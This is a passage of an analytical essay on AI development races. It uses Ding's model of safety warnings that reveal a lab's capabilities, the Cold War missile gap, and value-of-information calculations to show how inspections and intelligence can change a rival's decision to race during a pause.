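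Evidence about safety can also reveal a laboratory's capabilities. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof of a dangerous capability. Publishing lets others protect themselves, but a rival may infer that the laboratory has advanced and speed up its own development.

Suppose that 60% of the laboratories with such a finding are advanced, and that the rival gains by accelerating only if the laboratory it faces is more than 50% likely to be advanced. If the rival accelerates, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and any other laboratory loses 1. The cost of issuing a warning is spread evenly from 0 to 6. If a warning is worth 2 to the laboratory, Ding's formulas imply that laboratories issue warnings about 20% of findings and the rival accelerates after half of the warnings. If a subsidy raises the value to 3, they issue warnings about 30% and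 the rival accelerates after three quarters. The share of findings that lead to an acceleration more than doubles, from 10% to 22.5%. Half of the warnings come from advanced laboratories in both cases, so an analyst who studied only the content of the warnings would see no change.

Ding finds that voluntary warnings still reduce the overall risk of an accident when a laboratory's only reward for reporting is that others fix the danger. Adding a confidential channel also makes the rival less likely to accelerate after each public warning.

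Inspectors can't easily check whether a country has stopped without also learning something about its capability. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the security risk of letting a rival look inside. If that risk is large, an agreement that looks worthwhile in Gan's model may not be.

### The missile gap

The United States badly overestimated a rival in the late 1950s. In October 1957, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. This supposed lead became known as the missile gap. Photographs from American Corona reconnaissance satellites helped disprove it in 1961, when the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet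 Union had 4.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet bluff backfired. Moscow hoped that Washington would give up if it thought it was far behind, but Washington built missiles as fast as it could. They suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. They cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example of a wide, public gap that discourages racing. Under the treaty, countries such as Argentina and Brazil have not built nuclear weapons, although they are technically capable of doing so.

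Events after 1961 fit this account less well. The United States knew it was ahead by ten to one, yet by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles. It may have expected the Soviet Union to catch up, or the programme may have been hard to stop once contractors and the Air Force depended on it. The atomic bomb project followed a similar course. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one, but the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat was in sight.

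Correcting an underestimate had a much quicker effect. The United States had given its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. It then made the programme urgent and launched its own satellite four months later. These few cases suggest that bad news about a rival speeds up a race more readily than good news slows it down. If so, an accurate estimate is most useful before a large programme begins. This is only a hypothesis, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate a model, and nobody can test how better intelligence would have changed the 1950s.

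The missile gap shows that a government can misjudge a rival by a wide margin and act on the mistake for years, but not how often this would happen with AI or in which direction. Satellites can't photograph the capability of an unreleased model the way they could photograph missile sites. An AI system may also help to design its successor, which a missile doesn't, so a government that corrected its mistake after four years could be too late. The missile counts also don't show how much safety either side gave up, which the two models of disclosure are meant to predict.

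### Including the rival's response

Analysts can correct the earlier value-of-information calculation by treating intelligence as part of the policy. Let *b*₀ be how the follower behaves if the leader does not collect a piece of information *x*, and *b*₁ how it behaves if the leader does. The value of collecting it is

E[maxᵢ E(*u*ᵢ | *x*; *b*₁)] − maxᵢ E(*u*ᵢ; *b*₀).

The earlier formula used the same behaviour in both terms, so its result could never be negative.

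In the pause example, suppose the leader can learn the follower's catch-up time and then choose between a six-month pause and carrying on. The failure rate depends on what the follower knows and how it reacts:

| Follower | Failure rate without the information | Failure rate with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort is evenly spread, whatever anyone knows | 40% | 28.75% | 11.25 points better |
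| Knows its catch-up time and races whenever it can overtake | 40% | 30% | 10 points better |
| Matches the pause and never learns its catch-up time | 20% | 20% | None |
| Matches the pause until the leader's inspections reveal its catch-up time, then races whenever it can overtake | 20% | 30% | 10 points worse |

A follower might not know its catch-up time because it can't see the leader's unreleased models. If it thinks it has only an even chance of overtaking, it may decide that a race isn't worth the danger. Joint inspections would remove that doubt. If they showed a catch-up time under six months, the follower would race during a pause, so the leader would have to carry on and accept less time for safety work. Knowing the catch-up time still lowers the leader's failure rate by 10 percentage points, but the change in the follower's behaviour raises it by 20. Ignoring the inspectors and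 pausing anyway would be worse, with a failure rate of 60%.

A government may not know whether the follower understands its position or is holding back because it doesn't. With inspections, the failure rate is 30% in both cases. By the figures in the table, inspections are worth having unless the government is at least 75% sure that the follower is holding back out of ignorance.

Analysts building a larger model should compare three policies: a pause without new intelligence, a pause with secret collection, and a pause with mutual inspections. Each run should record what each side knows, including whether the follower knows it is being watched, and the follower should choose its effort based on what it knows. The model should also include a chance that the follower discovers secret collection, because it may then respond as it would to an open inspection, or more angrily.

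This makes takeoff length look more attractive to learn than catch-up time. Against a follower that races whenever it can overtake, learning takeoff length lowers the failure rate by 10 points, as much as learning catch-up time does. The leader can learn much about takeoff length from its own laboratories, without showing the follower how close it is to catching up. If the follower is holding back because it doesn't know how close it is, learning takeoff length in secret neither helps nor does harm.
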